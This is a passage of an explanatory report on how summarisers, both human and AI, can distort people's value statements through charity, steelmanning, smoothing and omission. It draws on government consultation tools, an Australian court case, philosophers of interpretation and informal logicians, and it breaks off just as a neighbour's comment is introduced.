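# Interpretive charity and steelmanning in summaries of other people's values

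## What changes when someone condenses a value statement?

A value statement is what a person says, in their own words, about what matters or what ought to be done, with whatever reasons they give. Governments, mediators and researchers collect these statements, sometimes by the thousand, and then need them shortened. In this report, the contributor is the person who made the statement, and the summariser is the person or language model that shortens it. The summariser cannot keep everything, and few people set out their values as tidy arguments, so the summariser has to decide how generously to read. A generous reading can recover what a hurried or angry contributor meant, but it can also attribute to them a better view than the one they hold.

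Take an invented comment, sent to a city that is planning its streets:

> Stop putting in bike lanes. Nobody uses them, they're for the new people with money, and I'm sick of being told how to live.

It is short, cross and, on one point, almost certainly exaggerated. What should the official who decides about the bike lanes get to read?

### Who condenses, and who reads only the summary

US federal agencies invite the public to comment on proposed rules. Contractors used to photocopy the comments, clip them apart and sort the clippings into categories, as the regulation scholar Cary Coglianese recalls in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026). Software now does some of that work. Chemnick (2025) reports in *How EPA could use AI in the endangerment repeal* that the Environmental Protection Agency has said it may use AI to help read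 and respond to comments.

The British government runs around 500 consultations a year and spends an estimated £20 million on analysing them, according to *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*. Its own AI tool, Consult, took about two hours to sort by theme the free-text answers among more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry (Horton, 2025, *Government-built AI ‘Consult’ Saves Thousands of Staff Days*). The government plans to roll out the tool across all of government in 2027, according to its notice *Consult* (2026).

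The published evaluation of Consult compares its sorting with that of human reviewers. On the water responses, the tool reached F1 scores (a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect) of 0.79 and 0.82, against 0.74 between the reviewers, according to *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. Those are good scores for sorting, but a theme label is itself a very short summary, and two sorters can agree perfectly on a label that the contributor would not recognise. The bike-lane comment could go under "opposition to cycling infrastructure", "fairness of investment" or "lack of consultation", and an official who saw only the tally would form a different idea of public opinion depending on the label.

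Many other people summarize what others value. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) mentions facilitators of citizens' assemblies, who write up the discussion for policymakers and the public, and the staff of members of parliament. It also found that language models tend to under-represent minority views when they write the summaries. Policy researchers can use *PolicyPulse* (2025), a tool that condenses online discussion into summaries of five or six words and shows a couple of full quotations. Slides by Erickson (2026) on uses of AI with public comments describe staff who put comments into a chatbot and ask for themes, and also quote someone who refuses to let AI read the letters for them.

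These changes matter more because decision-makers often don't read the originals, and the law may not require them to. In 2021 an Australian minister had to decide whether to restore the visa of Joseph McQueen, an American citizen. His department gave him a 13-page summary of McQueen's case, 15 pages of draft reasons for refusing, and 213 pages of letters and other material from McQueen and his supporters. The minister read only the summary and the draft reasons. Two lower courts held that he had to look at the letters himself. The High Court of Australia reversed them in *Minister for Immigration, Citizenship and Multicultural Affairs v McQueen* (2024), holding that a minister may read the summary alone if it is accurate and gives a full account of the essential content.

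That proviso depends heavily on what counts as "essential". McQueen had written by hand about his fear of losing his children. The court accepted that reading the original might leave a different impression, but it classed the handwriting and the colour of his language as further detail. It also repeated an earlier court's warning that a summary may be unsuitable where the force of an argument would be lost. The summariser has to decide what is essential, and a minister who reads only the summary will not see what was left out.

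### Charity, steelmanning and two relatives

Interpretive charity means choosing, from the readings the words allow, one that makes the speaker more reasonable, more consistent or more nearly right. Some charity is unavoidable, because a reader who took every sentence at its most foolish would never work out what anyone was talking about. The philosophers Donald Davidson and Hans-Georg Gadamer each made a version of this idea central to a theory of interpretation. The charity a summariser needs to understand what someone said at all can be called necessary charity.

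Beyond that minimum, charity can take several forms. The Volokh Conspiracy's *“Steelmanning” and Interpretive Charity*, a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, lists some of them: a reader can try to make a claim as true as possible, make it as coherent as possible, fit it into a wider philosophy, or remove its ugly implications. Applied to the bike-lane comment, these charitable approaches produce different summaries. A reader who wants the claim to be true will take "nobody uses them" as "few people use them". A reader who wants the comment to be coherent will notice that lanes nobody uses would do little for the new people with money, and may take "nobody" as "nobody from round here". Removing the ugly implications would mean playing down the hostility to newcomers.

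Steelmanning means building the strongest version of a view, whether or not the person who holds the view said or thought that version. The name plays on the straw man, the fallacy of refuting a different, usually weaker, claim instead of the one an opponent made. Summarizing the bike-lane comment as "This person hates cyclists" would be a straw man. Steelmanning is useful training for anyone who has to argue. The law teacher who wrote the Volokh Conspiracy post sometimes asks his students to write both sides of a case and grades them on the worse one.

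According to the post, steelmanning and charity are related but distinct. Charity is still interpretation, so at some point the reader has to admit that the speaker rejected the improved claim, or would never have thought of it. Steelmanning has no such limit, since on this account "it doesn't really matter what a particular person said" so long as the argument is the best available. People dispute how much good steelmanning does even in debate, but it creates a more specific problem in a summary, which carries somebody's name or at least counts as somebody's opinion. A debater can set aside what the original speaker thinks without harming anyone, but a summariser who does so changes the record of that speaker's views.

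The Ideological Turing Test checks whether someone can state a view convincingly enough that its holders would take the statement for one of their own. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed it at Econlib (2011), adapting Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation. In Caplan's design, an outsider joins five believers in a chat room, and readers who share the belief ask questions for an hour, then vote on who is faking. Passing means stating views "as clearly and persuasively as their proponents" do. The standard is to match the believers, so a statement much better than theirs would presumably arouse suspicion too.

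A summary that is too polite also seems likely to fail an ideological Turing test. The libertarian law professor Ilya Somin tried the test by simulating liberal arguments, and more readers thought he had failed than succeeded. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011), he blamed this partly on having used little of the other side's aggressive rhetoric. The result is weak evidence because his readers already knew he was a libertarian, but it suggests that people recognise their own views partly by tone.

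### Six ways to change a statement

The most obvious change is that something gets left out. Garcia and Cleven (2024), in *How Reflection Works in Transformative Dialogue/Mediation*, examined a recorded committee meeting in which a facilitator repeated members' remarks back to them. One member, whom they call Rena, talked about the difficulties of the group's next public event, including getting an audience. The facilitator mentioned the difficulties but not the audience. Garcia and Cleven think the audience was a side remark, and Rena did not object to its omission. She did object mildly to a smaller change. The facilitator had ended on how to present the topic, and Rena returned to her own phrase, how to get there from here. This is only one meeting with 13 such exchanges, but it shows how hard it is to guess which words a speaker cares about. Omission can also be deliberate. Jonathan Walter,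 a policy counsel at a civil rights organisation, warned in Government Executive that officials could have software ignore every comment that mentions race.

A summariser can also merge one statement with others. When Queensland consulted on protecting its wild rivers, 2,577 of the 3,602 submissions came through the website of one campaign group, the Wilderness Society. Some had their own introductory comments, and the minister's department did not go through them all to see how much they varied. According to Mondaq's *You really must properly read your government briefs*, a judge found the variations insignificant. Treating the variations as insignificant seems fair when counting support, but less clearly so when recording values, because contributors are likely to put their own reasons in the introduction to a form letter.

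Mediators routinely fill in unstated premises. In one example from *Reframing to Resolve Conflict*, a guide from Minnesota's Office of Collaboration and Dispute Resolution, an employee complains angrily that two colleagues don't even know the rules, let alone follow them. In the guide's model reply, the listener suggests that the issue is fairness, a word the employee never used, and asks whether that is right.

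The same guide has examples of summaries that change a statement's strength and scope. In one, an employee says that the organisation "totally lacks direction" and that everyone is complaining. The reply is that clear direction is important to the employee and that other people *may* share the concern. A summariser can also make a statement stronger, for example by turning a hesitant "I suppose" into a firm demand.

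Mediators disagree about whether to soften a party's tone. OCDR tells them to replace extreme words with more constructive ones while staying true to the person's needs. Garcia and Cleven describe this as typical of facilitative mediation, which aims at agreement. Transformative mediators, who aim to improve the conversation whether or not anyone agrees at the end, are taught to keep close to the party's own words, even when those are loud or negative, and not to soften them for the others in the room. In a summary of values, removing anger may remove information about priorities, because anger is often the only indication a contributor gives of how much something matters to them.

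Finally, a summariser can keep a contributor's conclusion but replace the reasons for it. A reader who checks only whether the contributor was for or against will miss the change. Officials respond to reasons, so if a contributor objects to a scheme because they think it is useless, and the summary says they find it unfair, the official will answer an objection the contributor did not make.

Two broader terms overlap with these six. Strengthening is any change that makes a statement better supported, more consistent or more acceptable. Smoothing is any change that removes anger, hedging, contradiction, extremity or personal voice. One edit can do both, and researchers have begun to measure how often language models do either.

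A mediator who misstates someone's view finds out quickly. OCDR's instruction is to keep trying until the person says you got it right. This amounts to asking for endorsement, the contributor's approval of a summary as an account of their own view. Someone who has sent a comment to a consultation is usually not available to ask, so the summariser has to aim directly at fidelity, the degree to which a summary keeps the contributor's conclusion, reasons, strength of commitment and tone.

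### One comment, three summaries

A close summary of the bike-lane comment might read: "The contributor opposes any more bike lanes, says that nobody uses them and that they are for wealthy newcomers, and is sick of being told how to live." Even this involves small decisions. "Wealthy newcomers" is a little more formal than "the new people with money", and "any more" depends on reading "stop putting in" as a request to build no new lanes, not to remove existing ones.

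A charitable summary changes "nobody" to "few people": "The contributor opposes any more bike lanes, says that *few people* use them and that they are for wealthy newcomers, and is sick of being told how to live." "Nobody" can mean this because people who say that nobody goes to a restaurant rarely mean that it is empty.

A steelman reads quite differently: "Transport money should first serve poorer long-standing residents, and the city should decide with them how to spend it."

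| The comment | Charitable summary | Steelman |
|---|---|---|
| "Stop putting in bike lanes" | Flat opposition, kept | A rule about whose needs come first |
| "Nobody uses them" | "Few people use them" | Gone |
| "They're for the new people with money" | Kept | A claim of fairness for poorer, long-standing residents |
| "I'm sick of being told how to live" | Kept | A demand for consultation |

Both grievances in the steelman come from the comment, one about whom the city spends money on and the other about who decides. The steelman puts them in terms a transport planner can act on. This may well get the contributor a better hearing, because an official who reads "nobody uses them" can look up the bicycle counts, find riders, and dismiss the comment.

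But the new version commits the contributor to things the old one did not. Suppose poorer, long-standing residents ask for a protected lane to the bus station. The priority rule would put that lane near the top of the list, even though the contributor said to stop. Somebody who is sick of being told how to live may want the city to leave them alone, and could see an invitation to a planning workshop as more interference. The comment does not establish that its author has lived there long or is short of money; the steelman infers both from the author's resentment of people who are new and rich. Because the steelman omits the claim about usage, the official can neither correct it nor learn that the contributor believes it.

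The contributor might read the steelman and say "yes, that's what I meant", or they might equally say that they meant bike lanes. So the summariser may have substituted a different view for theirs.

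## Can anyone summarise a view without reading it charitably?

Several philosophers have argued that nobody can work out what a speaker's words mean without some charity, because doing so already involves assuming that the speaker is fairly sensible. If they are right, a summariser who is afraid of substituting a different view cannot give up charity altogether and report only what the contributor's words mean. Their argument is strong, but it is about what understanding anyone requires, and a summariser can easily mistake it for permission to improve what contributors say.

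### Who is Charles talking about?

The philosopher Neil Wilson named the principle of charity in 1959, in a paper about metaphysics. He imagined a man called Charles who uses the name "Caesar" in five sentences. Charles says that Caesar conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, was murdered on the Ides of March, was addicted to the ablative absolute (a Latin construction), and was married to Boudica. An interpreter who understands Charles's other words but knows no Roman history tries to work out who Caesar is by checking every individual in the universe. One man fits four of the sentences, and a different man fits the one about Boudica.

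In *Knowledge and Content*, a doctoral thesis on theories of interpretation, Siantonas (2023) quotes Wilson's rule for deciding whom Charles means, which is to pick whoever will "make the largest possible number of Charles' statements true". By this rule, Charles means Julius Caesar.

The rule does not correct Charles's mistake. The interpreter had to decide which man Charles meant before anyone could call it a mistake. "Charles thinks that Julius Caesar married Boudica" is an accurate report, and the interpreter needed charity to produce it. A report that quietly replaced Boudica with Calpurnia, Caesar's actual wife, would make Charles look better but misrepresent what he thinks.

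Wilson hardly argued for his rule, and he applied it only to names. W. V. O. Quine applied it more widely and gave a reason for it in *Word and Object* (1960). He imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider has learned. If these people constantly contradict themselves according to her dictionary, Quine thought, she should suspect the dictionary, since "one's interlocutor's silliness, beyond a certain point, is less likely than bad translation". Siantonas compares this to David Hume's argument about miracles, in which one asks which is more likely, that the miracle happened or that the witness is wrong.

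The result of comparing likelihoods can vary from case to case, though. The linguist in her first month has probably made many bad translations. An official reading an English comment in English has made far fewer mistakes, so when the comment seems silly, the official has less reason to decide that it must mean something else.

### Solving for meaning and belief together

Donald Davidson turned charity into a general theory in the 1970s. His interpreter has no dictionary and doesn't know what the speaker believes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains, she can't work out what people believe from what they say without knowing what their words mean, and she can't work out what their words mean without some idea of what they believe. Davidson concluded in *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) that she has to work out beliefs and meanings at the same time.

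He lets her begin with evidence about which sentences a speaker holds true, which she can often tell without understanding them. She notices that a speaker, Kurt, holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining near him and not otherwise, and she would like to conclude that the sentence means that it is raining. But the pattern would be the same if "Es regnet" meant that the weather was dry and Kurt was always wrong about it. She has to rule this out by assuming that Kurt is usually right about such things.

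That gives her a few sentences about rain and rabbits. Whether Kurt holds many other sentences true, including most sentences about values, doesn't change with his surroundings, so she has to interpret them by how they fit with everything else he holds true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly identifies two assumptions in Davidson's principle, that a speaker's beliefs are broadly consistent with one another and that the simplest of them are about the things in the world that cause them. The interpreter uses her early guesses about meaning to work out more of Kurt's beliefs, uses those beliefs to correct the guesses, and repeats this until there is nothing left to correct.

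A charitable interpreter can still conclude that a speaker is wrong. Siantonas imagines someone who stands some way from a window on a cloudy day, with condensation running down the glass, and says "Es regnet" ("It's raining"). Kurt, who is right beside the window, objects. The interpreter could treat the sentence as true by deciding that it also applies to wet windows, but then she would have to explain why Kurt objected. It is simpler to say that the speaker mistook the condensation for rain, which is understandable from that distance on a cloudy day.

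Davidson argues that an interpreter should assume people are *mostly* right because someone can only be mistaken about a thing if they also believe many true things about it. In another of Siantonas's examples, someone wrongly says that there is milk in the fridge. If they also didn't believe that there was a fridge in the house, or that fridges are cold, it would be hard to say that their false belief was about milk in a fridge rather than something else. Davidson limits the claim in *The Problem of Objectivity*, where he says that nearly any particular belief of ours may be false, but most of them can't be false together.

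He later said in an interview that "charity" was a misnomer. The interpreter assumes that Kurt can recognise rain because she has no other way to start, not as a favour to him.

### Does the speaker have to want the right things too?

In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) applies charity to desires as well as beliefs. He imagines an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a speaker, Karl, but nothing about his mind. One of the constraints Lewis puts on this interpreter is that Karl should come out believing what he ought to believe and desiring what he ought to desire, by our standards. Lewis says the standards should be ours because it makes no sense to go by an opinion we don't hold.

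Taken crudely, this means giving Karl our own beliefs and desires wherever the other evidence permits. A summariser who did that would find that every vague comment supported the summariser's own politics. Lewis thought it more charitable to allow for the ways in which Karl's life may have led him into understandable error. His improved version requires Karl and us to have two things in common. One is an inductive method, *M*, which leads from evidence to beliefs. The other is a system of basic values, *V*, which leads from beliefs to particular desires. Roughly:

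- *M*(our evidence) ≈ our beliefs, and *M*(Karl's evidence) ≈ Karl's beliefs
- *V*(our beliefs) ≈ our desires, and *V*(Karl's beliefs) ≈ Karl's desires

So Karl can want very different things from us without having different basic values. Suppose everybody wants fewer deaths on the road. Those of us who believe bike lanes prevent crashes will want more bike lanes, and Karl, who believes they hold up ambulances, will want fewer. The approximation signs also matter, because Lewis accepts that training can change even people's basic values. His example is that Karl may or may not have learned to like raw eel.

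This picture suggests that opponents often share values and differ about facts, which appeals to anyone who summarises political disagreements, but it is a guess about any particular opponent. Karl's values only have to match ours approximately, so he may oppose bike lanes because he dislikes cyclists.

Some of Lewis's other constraints limit how flattering an interpretation can be. Karl's beliefs and desires have to give him good reasons for what he does, so if he parks in the bike lane every morning, an interpreter can't easily credit him with a deep concern for cyclists. His beliefs should also normally show in what he is disposed to say. Lewis suspected there should be a similar principle for desires, but he did not see how to state it. His hesitation seems reasonable, since people ask for things they don't much want and keep quiet about things they do want.

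Lewis preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires from all of his behaviour before turning to his language. A summariser usually has only some of a person's language to work from. Lewis also said he was asking what makes it the case that Karl believes and desires what he does, not describing a practical method for finding this out. If we knew every physical fact about Karl, the requirement that he be reasonable might do much to settle what he wants. If we have only three lines of text, that requirement leaves many possibilities open, and Lewis's account doesn't justify choosing the most attractive one.

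Davidson connected his theory to values in another essay, *Expressing Evaluations*, where he points out that people constantly express approval and disapproval without using evaluative words. Friends with similar tastes who are shopping for a car can tell each other what they like by mentioning the gear ratios. He thought meaning, belief and desire each depend on the other two, so an interpreter can't work out what people mean and believe before working out what they want. In the bike-lane comment, "nobody uses them" is grammatically a report about traffic. A reader takes it as a complaint because the writer obviously wants the city to stop, but the same words from a keen cyclist could be a recommendation.

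In the same essay, Davidson distinguishes what a sentence means from what the speaker is using it to do. A farmer says to Ellen, "This pig is fat." His words mean that the pig is fat, he is asserting that it is, and he hopes that she will buy it. He could also have tried to get her to buy it by asking a question or ordering her to look at the pig. An interpreter needs to notice all of this. Someone who reports only that the farmer wants to sell a pig leaves out his claim that it is fat, which Ellen may want to check before buying it.

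### What anyone would have thought in their place

In 1973 Richard Grandy proposed a rival to charity called the principle of humanity, which says to ascribe to people what you would have believed and wanted in their position, mistakes included. In his main example, as Siantonas retells it, Paul arrives at a party, looks at a man drinking a martini, and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." That man is not a philosopher, but there is a philosopher with a martini out in the garden, where Paul can't see him. An interpreter who cared only about making Paul's sentence true would take Paul to mean the man in the garden, even though Paul doesn't know that man exists.

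The same thing can happen to a value statement. Here is another invented comment, this time about a hostel for homeless people:

> I read in the *Echo* that break-ins doubled after the last hostel opened. Don't put another one on Mill Street. Families should come first.

Suppose the *Echo*'s story was about houses and was wrong, because house burglaries had not increased. The word "break-ins" also covers break-ins to parked cars, which had doubled, but the *Echo* didn't mention those and the contributor has never heard of them.

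An interpreter who maximises truth will write, "The contributor opposes another hostel because *thefts from cars* doubled after the last one opened, and thinks that families should come first." An interpreter who follows Grandy will write the same summary but give the reason as "because they believe that *house burglaries* doubled after the last one opened".

The truth-maximising summary makes the contributor seem better informed than they are. An official who read it might offer brighter street lights where people park, which would do little for someone worried about their house. Grandy's principle produces a less flattering summary, but it lets the official see the false belief and reply to it.

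Few philosophers would defend maximising the truth of a speaker's beliefs regardless of other considerations. According to Siantonas, Davidson shifted within a single 1973 paper from talk of maximising agreement with the speaker to talk of optimising it, and he allowed for "intelligible error". Under Lewis's improved principle, we also ascribe to Karl the errors we would have made with his evidence and training. So their disagreement with Grandy is smaller than the rival names suggest. Where they still disagree, a summariser has good reason to side with Grandy, because people's mistaken beliefs are part of their view.

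The principle of humanity also has difficulties. Grandy recommended it because he thought translation was mainly for predicting behaviour, and nobody can predict much from beliefs and desires that fit together too strangely. Siantonas imagines a man who wants to dance with an abacus and believes that this will halve Leeds United's shots on goal. An interpreter who can't tell what the man will do next has a practical reason to look for another translation, but no evidence that he doesn't want to dance with an abacus.

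McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, ran into a similar gap when attacking Davidson's principle. He proposes that interpreters assume only that people generally trust their own experience, which still allows them to be massively wrong. According to Siantonas, McGinn accepts that somebody who systematically distrusted their own experience could exist, though nobody could interpret them. Contributors to a consultation are rarely that strange, but some have unusual reasons. A summariser who asks "what would I have meant by this?" is liable to replace those reasons with ordinary ones, especially when they know nothing about the contributor's life.

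### Trust and suspicion in reading texts

Hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation that grew up around scripture, law and classical literature, deals with similar questions but doesn't involve unknown languages. Friedrich Schleiermacher, the German theologian who did much to shape its modern form in the early nineteenth century, said that an interpreter should understand an author at first as well as the author did, and then better. By "better" he largely meant making explicit what authors do without noticing, such as following the rules of their language or the habits of a genre. A grammarian, for example, can understand a novelist's sentences better than the novelist does without improving any of them. Schleiermacher's advice is therefore not mainly a licence for steelmanning, though it can sound like one.

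Schleiermacher also thought that a careful interpreter expects misunderstanding as a matter of course and has to work for understanding at every point. This is good advice for summarisers, since a reading may make immediate sense to them because it matches what they already think.

Hans-Georg Gadamer, in *Truth and Method* (1960), is closer to Davidson. He argued that readers approach a text with a presumption of completeness, expecting it to be both coherent and true. Someone who gets a letter from a friend abroad initially assumes that things are as the friend describes them. They ask why the friend holds these opinions only when that assumption fails, perhaps because the letter contradicts something they know.

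A consultation reverses this order. The official reads the bike-lane comment mainly to find out what this person thinks, and could get better information about bike lanes from a traffic counter. Gadamer thought readers fall back on the question of what a person thinks when their ordinary reading has broken down. His presumption can help a summariser see how the parts of a comment fit together, but it gives no reason to keep treating the comment as true once it has turned out to be false. Gadamer also rejected Schleiermacher's formula. He thought later readers understand a text differently rather than better, which is awkward for anyone whose summary has to stand in for the original.

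In *Freud and Philosophy* (1965), Paul Ricoeur contrasted two attitudes a reader can take. A trusting reader tries to recover the meaning of a text and is prepared to learn from it, while a suspicious reader treats the apparent meaning as a disguise. Ricoeur's examples of suspicion were Marx, Nietzsche and Freud, who saw class interest, the will to power and unconscious wishes behind what people say. He thought interpretation needed both attitudes.

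Suspicion, like charity, can lead a summariser to report what they think lies behind a comment instead of the comment itself. A suspicious official might decide that the bike-lane comment is really about envy, while a charitable one might decide that it is really about fairness.

### Where necessary charity ends

Davidson's argument is about a speaker's beliefs taken together, and most of the beliefs it relies on are too obvious to write down. The bike-lane commenter believes that the city has streets, that bicycles have wheels, that lanes take up room and that some people have more money than others. Someone can be right about thousands of things like this and still be wrong about every disputed point, and value statements tend to be about disputed points. So a summariser can grant a contributor all the charity Davidson requires and still have no reason to improve any of their sentences.

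The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar distinction. On Davidson's account, nobody can interpret without the principle of charity, but any particular belief an interpreter ascribes by using it remains open to correction. An interpreter therefore can't conclude that a person meant something true just because interpretation requires charity.

Davidson accepted that more than one theory of a speaker will fit all the evidence equally well, which may leave the summariser some freedom. But his own comparison suggests that the summariser can't switch theories to make a particular comment look better. He likened such theories to Celsius and Fahrenheit, which assign different numbers to the same temperatures without either being wrong. Anyone who changes scale has to change every reading. Someone who records Monday in Celsius and Tuesday in Fahrenheit, because Tuesday looks warmer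 that way, has muddled the records. In the same way, a reader who takes a contributor's "nobody" to mean "few people" where that makes the contributor look sensible has to be prepared to read it that way even where it doesn't help the contributor.

Too much charity can lead a reader to deny that anyone held a view at all. As Siantonas reads him, Davidson once suggested that nobody has ever really believed that the earth is flat, because people so wrong about it would hardly have been thinking about the earth. Siantonas answers that Aristotle argued against people who did believe it, three of whom he named, and that it is surely more charitable to Aristotle to accept that his opponents existed. In a public dispute, too, an improved version of one side's view could easily make the other side's objections look pointless. Quentin Skinner and Yitzhak Melamed have made related complaints about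 charitable histories of philosophy.

Charity can still guide the reading of a single sentence when there is evidence about how the speaker uses words or what the speaker could have known. Reading "nobody uses them" as "few people use them" passes this test, since the contributor who commented on the bike lanes has presumably seen a cyclist. The reading would be fair even if the city's counts showed that the lanes were packed. The contributor would still have meant that few people use them, and would have been wrong. But if the summariser finds that fewer people ride than the city had forecast, and writes that the lanes "are less popular than expected", the summariser makes the same mistake as the interpreter who thinks that Paul is talking about the man in the garden, because the contributor may never have heard of the forecast.

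The comment can also be made coherent in more than one way. "Nobody" could mean "nobody from round here", or the city could have built the lanes to please newcomers who then kept driving to work. Coherence doesn't favour either reading, so the summariser can keep the contributor's own words.

Much the same is true of the values in the comment. To understand "I'm sick of being told how to live", a reader has to know what it is like to want to be left alone, and see that this is part of the objection to the lanes. No further charity is necessary, because a reader can understand every word without supposing that the commenter has a principle about fair public spending, or would accept one if offered it.

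## When does a stronger version stop being the speaker's view?

A summariser can understand the bike-lane comment without crediting the commenter with a principle about fair public spending. Some philosophers think the summariser should strengthen the comment anyway. People who write well often get their reasons across better than people who write badly, so a summary that sticks closely to everyone's words passes this inequality on to its readers.

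### The case for helping people who argue badly

In *Charity for Moral Reasons?*, Stevens (2021) holds that people who argue with each other have a moral duty to be charitable, although other considerations can outweigh it. They should assume that the other person has reasons to offer, and that those reasons make sense from that person's perspective. Asking people what they meant can't always replace these assumptions, because some people can't put their reasons any better than they already have, some are still working out what their reasons are, and sometimes there is no way to ask.

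Stevens's main argument is about respect. When you argue with someone, you treat them as a person whose reasons count. If you make no real effort to understand those reasons, you were only pretending, and Stevens thinks this humiliates people. It can also deprive them of influence, much as if you let them raise a hand in a vote and then didn't count it. She is writing about live arguments, not documents, but a government that asks the public for comments also implies that their reasons count.

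The philosopher Michael Scriven gave a more practical reason in 1976, which Lewiński (2012) discusses in *The Paradox of Charity*. If you attack someone's careless wording, they can reword it slightly and you have to start again. If an official answers the bike-lane comment by pointing out that forty people rode past the counter yesterday, the commenter may well write back that forty is hardly anybody.

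Teachers often strengthen what their students say. In *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014), Aikin and Casey imagine a student called Alfredo in a class on John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose for their society if they knew nothing about their own place in it. Alfredo objects that we can't know what we'll be interested in if we know nothing about ourselves. His professor calls this an interesting point and says Alfredo is suggesting that Rawls overlooks how our social relations make us who we are. Aikin and Casey admit that it would be a stretch to say Alfredo meant this, but they approve of the professor's reply because it shows him how to improve his contribution. Alfredo is also in the room and can protest, and nobody is relying on the professor to learn what he thinks.

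Informal logicians, who study arguments in everyday language, disagree about how far such help should go. Scriven let critics reword a passage slightly so that it said something a sensible person would be more likely to have meant. Ralph Johnson replied in 1981, "Benefit of the doubt, si; whitewash, no!" He complained that Scriven's critic is handed a skeleton and has to supply the flesh and blood, which he called welfare rather than charity. Johnson wanted to keep charity for fully expressed arguments by serious people on serious matters. The bike-lane comment would probably not qualify, since its writer never explains how the complaints support the demand, and neither would much of what the public sends in. Stevens rejects a similar remark Johnson made about sloppy arguers, because many people argue sloppily through no fault of their own.

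Trudy Govier's position is easier to apply to a consultation. She puts the words and their context first, and uses charity only to choose between readings that these support equally well. She presumes that people are trying to give good reasons for things they believe, but not that they succeed.

This matters most where an argument leaves a premise out, as most everyday arguments do. Lewiński reports a warning from Douglas Walton and Chris Reed that a charitable reader who supplies the missing premise will typically choose one the arguer never endorsed, which is a kind of straw man. The bike-lane comment has a gap between "nobody uses them" and "stop". A reader could fill it with the principle that a city shouldn't pay for things few residents use, but that principle would also commit the contributor to closing a little-used branch library, which they may not want.

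Govier worried more broadly that with strong charity "we will seek understanding of others to find only ourselves". Stevens calls this toxic charity and thinks it can humiliate people as badly as making no effort at all, because it implies that their reasons need changing before anyone can take them seriously. She argues that the reader should look for the reasons the speaker is trying to give, as the speaker sees them, rather than reasons the reader finds convincing. She accepts that nobody can do this completely, and she wants interpreters to offer their readings for correction wherever they can.

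### Stronger by whose standards?

"The strongest interpretation" is ambiguous even between people who agree about what matters. In one of Lewiński's examples, someone says, "I wouldn't go out with him, because mathematicians are so boring." This could mean that all mathematicians are boring, which is the boldest claim, or that some are, which is the easiest to defend. But a premise that is easier to defend may prove less. If "he's a liar" only means that he once told a lie, it is probably true, but it is a poor reason never to trust him. Similarly, "few people use them" is easier to defend than "nobody uses them", but it gives the city a little less reason to stop.

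Differences in values make the problem much worse. *Dangers of steelmanning / principle of charity*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, illustrates this with an ancient Roman who travels to the present day. The example follows another blogger's account of the Roman dole, in which it had little to do with concern for the poor and instead displayed Rome's wealth, made the emperor popular and honoured the goddess Annona. The Roman reads an article urging President Obama to raise unemployment benefits. He can't see why anyone would give money to people who don't work for it, and he thinks it right that an upper class should rule. Then he remembers being told about steelmanning. He decides that higher benefits would demonstrate America's power to its people and please Annona, and he wonders why the writer didn't simply say this.

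The Roman has found an argument that is stronger by his own standards. If he described the article to the Senate, he would get only its conclusion right.

A commenter on the post objected that this wasn't really steelmanning, because the Roman had only found his existing beliefs confirmed and hadn't built a case against his own position. The poster answered that the Roman could have started out opposed to higher benefits, in which case he did find an argument against something he believed. That seems right, but the Roman still never tests his opinion about what benefits are for.

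You can strengthen a factual claim by finding better evidence, which other people can check. To strengthen a claim about what matters, you have to find a better reason for wanting something, and you will judge which reason is better by your own values or those of your intended reader. A law teacher at The Volokh Conspiracy more or less recommends using your own. He suggests looking for other premises that would bring an argument closer to your position, and asking which version "hits closest to home for me". This is good practice for a lawyer with a closed mind, but it doesn't show what the other person's premises were.

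Steelmanning can also make opponents easier to dismiss. A comment under *steelmanning as an especially insidious form of strawmanning*, another LessWrong post, describes two people who favour different policies because they care about different things. One of them steelmans the other's policy by supposing that it serves the value he himself cares about, finds that it doesn't serve that value very well, and dismisses it. A planner who cares mainly about road safety could do this to the bike-lane comment. She could suppose that the contributor, who never mentioned crashes, thinks bike lanes cause them, then look up the crash figures and find nothing to worry about.

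Opponents are often bad at guessing what would count as a strong argument for the other side. In Noahpinion's *Against steelmanning*, the economics blogger Noah Smith recalls that an editor at the *Washington Post* asked him to make the strongest possible case for Donald Trump's economic proposals. He refused, partly because he couldn't have done it well. He gives the example of mass deportation, which he opposes. The best honest argument he could offer for it might be that it would leave room for much more legal immigration, which would presumably appall most of its supporters.

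The "insidious" post goes further, arguing that when two people disagree deeply, the one who steelmans has usually already considered every argument he can invent for the other side and found none of them convincing. His best version of the opposing view is therefore an argument he already rejects. If his opponent insists on her original argument, which seems even worse to him, he thinks less of her. This is based on one person's frustrating conversations, and it can't be true in general, since people do sometimes persuade themselves while trying to state the other side's case. But another comment on the post offers a little support. It describes an exercise by Peter Boghossian in which two opponents each write down their best reason and then guess what the other has written. The guess is usually wrong, and the commenter couldn't remember anyone saying that their opponent's guess was better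 than the reason they had written themselves.

### Iron men

Improving one person's view can also be unfair to whoever disagreed with it. Aikin and Casey call an improved version an iron man, and they think it can be a fallacy for the same reasons as a straw man. In a 2012 television interview, Lesley Stahl asked the Republican congressman Eric Cantor how his party's opposition to tax rises fitted with Ronald Reagan's having raised taxes. Cantor wrongly denied that Reagan had raised them. A blogger then defended Cantor by arguing that taxes were lower overall when Reagan left office than when he arrived, and accused Stahl of dishonesty.

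The blogger's claim about the overall level of tax is much easier to defend than Cantor's, but Cantor hadn't made it and Stahl hadn't denied it. By presenting this stronger claim as Cantor's view, the blogger made Stahl seem to have misunderstood him, and so made a straw man of her position.

Lewiński calls the general problem the paradox of charity. A reader who is charitable to one side of a dispute easily becomes uncharitable to the other, because each side has been responding to what the other actually said. In his example, a student says that the weekend wasn't bad, because some of his friends got into a sold-out concert. A sceptical friend asks how many. The most charitable reading of "some" is "at least one", since a single ticket then makes the claim true, but this reading makes the sceptic look petty for asking. Lewiński sees no reason the sceptic should have to accept it. He would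 limit charity to doubts that nobody can resolve, and use the context to determine which side gets the benefit.

Consultations produce such pairs constantly. Suppose that one of the bike-lane contributor's neighbours writes in too:

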